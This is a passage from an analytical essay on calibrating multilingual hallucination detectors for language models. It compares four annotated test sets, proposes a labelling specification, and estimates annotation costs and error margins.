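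The protocol must also specify whether a misspelled name counts as a hallucination. Creo and colleagues give an example from the English part of Mu-SHROOM. Asked what the Dutch swimmer Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for, a model wrote that "Petra van Stoveren" had won silver in Beijing in 2008. She won gold in Los Angeles in 1984. One annotator could mark the misspelled name, another the medal, another the year and place, and another the whole answer. In languages that write foreign names in their own script, several spellings may be acceptable, so annotators need an even clearer rule.

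Models also sometimes reply in the wrong language. Datta and colleagues noticed that models often answered in English, so they wrote instructions in each language to prevent it. Without these instructions, their matching rule would have marked a correct English answer to a Bengali question as a hallucination, because the answer wouldn't contain the Bengali name.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *AraHalluEval*, asked native Arabic speakers to label answers and summaries from 12 models, and counted words in another language as a separate type of error. Two Arabic models differed in how often they made this error when answering questions, with Fanar making it in 15% of its answers and Allam in only 3%. Alansari and Luqman include these errors in their overall hallucination score, where they make up most of Fanar's departures from instructions and context. But switching to English doesn't make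 a statement false or unsupported, so it is better to report such answers separately, as a problem for users who can't read them.

### What the existing test sets offer

Four test sets show what is currently available to someone who wants to check a detector in several languages.

| Test set | Languages | Source of the errors | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mu-SHROOM | 14 | Natural, from 38 models | People labelled the answers |
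| PsiloQA | The same 14 | Natural, from 24 models | People checked 100 English items labelled by GPT-4o |
| Halluverse-M3 | English, Arabic, Hindi, Turkish | Inserted by a language model | Two native speakers per language labelled the items |
| Multi-Hall-SA | English and four South African languages | Inserted by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Two speakers per language checked 500 items each |

Mu-SHROOM comes closest to what a calibration set should be, because people labelled errors that models had made on their own. Its languages include Basque, Catalan, Chinese and Hindi. According to ODESIA's *mu shroom 2025 es* (2025), a catalogue entry for the Spanish part, the release includes the annotators' original labels and the Wikipedia pages they used. Researchers can therefore recalculate a detector's score using only the labels annotators agreed on, or using every label any annotator gave.

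*SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, 2025), the paper that introduced the competition, reports high disagreement between annotators over which words were hallucinated. The test set has only about 100 to 150 answers per language, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

PsiloQA is much larger and much cheaper. Labelling it with GPT-4o cost an estimated $535. Rykov and colleagues estimate that human labels for the question-answering part of RAGTruth, a smaller English set, cost about $3,000. On 100 English items, the text GPT-4o marked overlapped with the combined human labels by 71%, compared with 77% between pairs of annotators. This is good agreement for English, but nobody made the same check in the other 13 languages.

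There is indirect evidence that the labels are useful elsewhere. The joint classifier trained on PsiloQA overlapped with the human labels of Mu-SHROOM by 72% in Hindi and 66% in Arabic. The overlap was only 45% in Spanish and 38% in Chinese, although both languages have plenty of digital text. A language's resources are therefore a poor guide to whether a detector will work in it. The differences could also arise because annotators in some languages marked longer stretches of text than those in others.

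PsiloQA is also limited as a calibration set because it has few hallucination-free answers for measuring specificity. Nearly four-fifths of its answers contain a hallucination because the researchers deliberately asked difficult questions.

In *Halluverse-M3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label edited answers and summaries. Agreement between labellers (kappa) ranged from 0.74 in Hindi to 0.83 in English. The team then asked models which of three types of error each text contained. GPT-4o was right 89% of the time on English answers and 81% on Hindi ones. But every text contained an error and the models only had to classify it, so the results give no false-alarm rate. GPT-4o had also inserted the errors, which may have made them easier for it to recognise.

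When the language model inserted errors by changing the relation between two things in Turkish or Hindi, the result was often ungrammatical, and annotators had to reject it. If such texts stay in a test set, a detector can score well by spotting bad grammar. The researchers translated all their material from English, so the set contains no questions originally written in Arabic, Hindi or Turkish.

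Multi-Hall-SA avoids translation artefacts because it uses existing government pages in each language. It has equal numbers of true and false statements, so researchers can measure sensitivity and specificity separately. Both checkers accepted 90% of the 2,000 statement pairs they examined. But each statement contains a single fact with at most one changed detail, and checking that is much easier than finding an error in a long answer.

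None of the four datasets is enough to calibrate a detector for a current chatbot. Those with natural errors have either few items per language or labels that nobody checked outside English, and the thoroughly checked ones use inserted errors. The datasets are more useful for ruling out bad detectors, since a detector that fails on simple government statements in Sepedi is unlikely to do better on real conversations.

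### A specification and its cost

A detection method for many languages should meet these requirements:

- The prompts come from speakers of each language, and include local subjects as well as ones that are familiar everywhere.
- The definition and the unit of scoring are the same in every language, with written rules for spelling variants and answers in the wrong language.
- The detector searches references in the language itself and in at least one language with more text, and reports unsupported claims separately from contradicted ones.
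- The training data includes examples in each language. Machine-made labels are acceptable for this purpose.
- Native speakers label about 200 random outputs in each language without seeing the detector's verdicts, and a second speaker repeats at least 50 of them.
- The evaluator publishes sensitivity, specificity and agreement for each language, and corrects each rate with that language's own figures.
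- If a language has no human labels, the evaluator publishes no rate for it.

Distinguishing training labels from calibration labels keeps the cost down. In tests by Rykov and colleagues, a classifier trained on the English part of PsiloQA had an overlap of 59% with Mu-SHROOM's human labels in English, compared with 40% for one trained on the human-labelled set. PsiloQA's machine-made set was larger, which may be the reason. Mistakes in training labels do limited damage because calibration will reveal a poor detector, whereas mistakes in calibration labels directly affect the published rate.

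Labelling 200 outputs in each of 30 languages, or 6,000 in total, takes 1,000 hours at ten minutes per output. That costs about $25,000 at the $25 an hour that RAGTruth's annotators received. Repeating 50 labels per language adds a quarter to the cost. For short answers that take two minutes each, the total including repeats falls to about $6,000. Some languages will cost more because qualified annotators are hard to find.

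This covers one model and one task. A detector's error rates can change with the model it checks, as Fiedler's experiment showed, and with the task. Covering four models and two tasks would therefore take 48,000 labels. Cost already limits much smaller projects. Alansari and Luqman used only 300 questions and 100 articles in one language because labelling more would have been too expensive, and the 12 models they tested still produced thousands of outputs to check.

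Evaluators need fewer labels if they sample more heavily from the outputs that the detector flagged and then weight the results. For the example detector in English, labelling 40 flagged and 60 unflagged outputs gives about the same margin as labelling 200 random ones, provided that the detector has scored a very large number of outputs. If specificity falls to 80%, evaluators need about 130 labels instead of 100. The total for 30 languages would then be between 3,000 and 4,000 labels. However, only one or two of the 60 unflagged outputs would be hallucinated, so a single disputed label could noticeably change the estimate.

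Even the full 6,000 labels wouldn't be enough to rank the languages. With 200 random labels per language and a true hallucination rate of 10%, the margin of error is 4.2 points. If all 30 languages had that rate, chance would typically spread the estimates from about 6% to 14%, so the model would appear to hallucinate more than twice as often in one language as in another. The labels are enough to identify a language where the rate is 25%, which is probably what a company needs to know before it offers a chatbot in that language.
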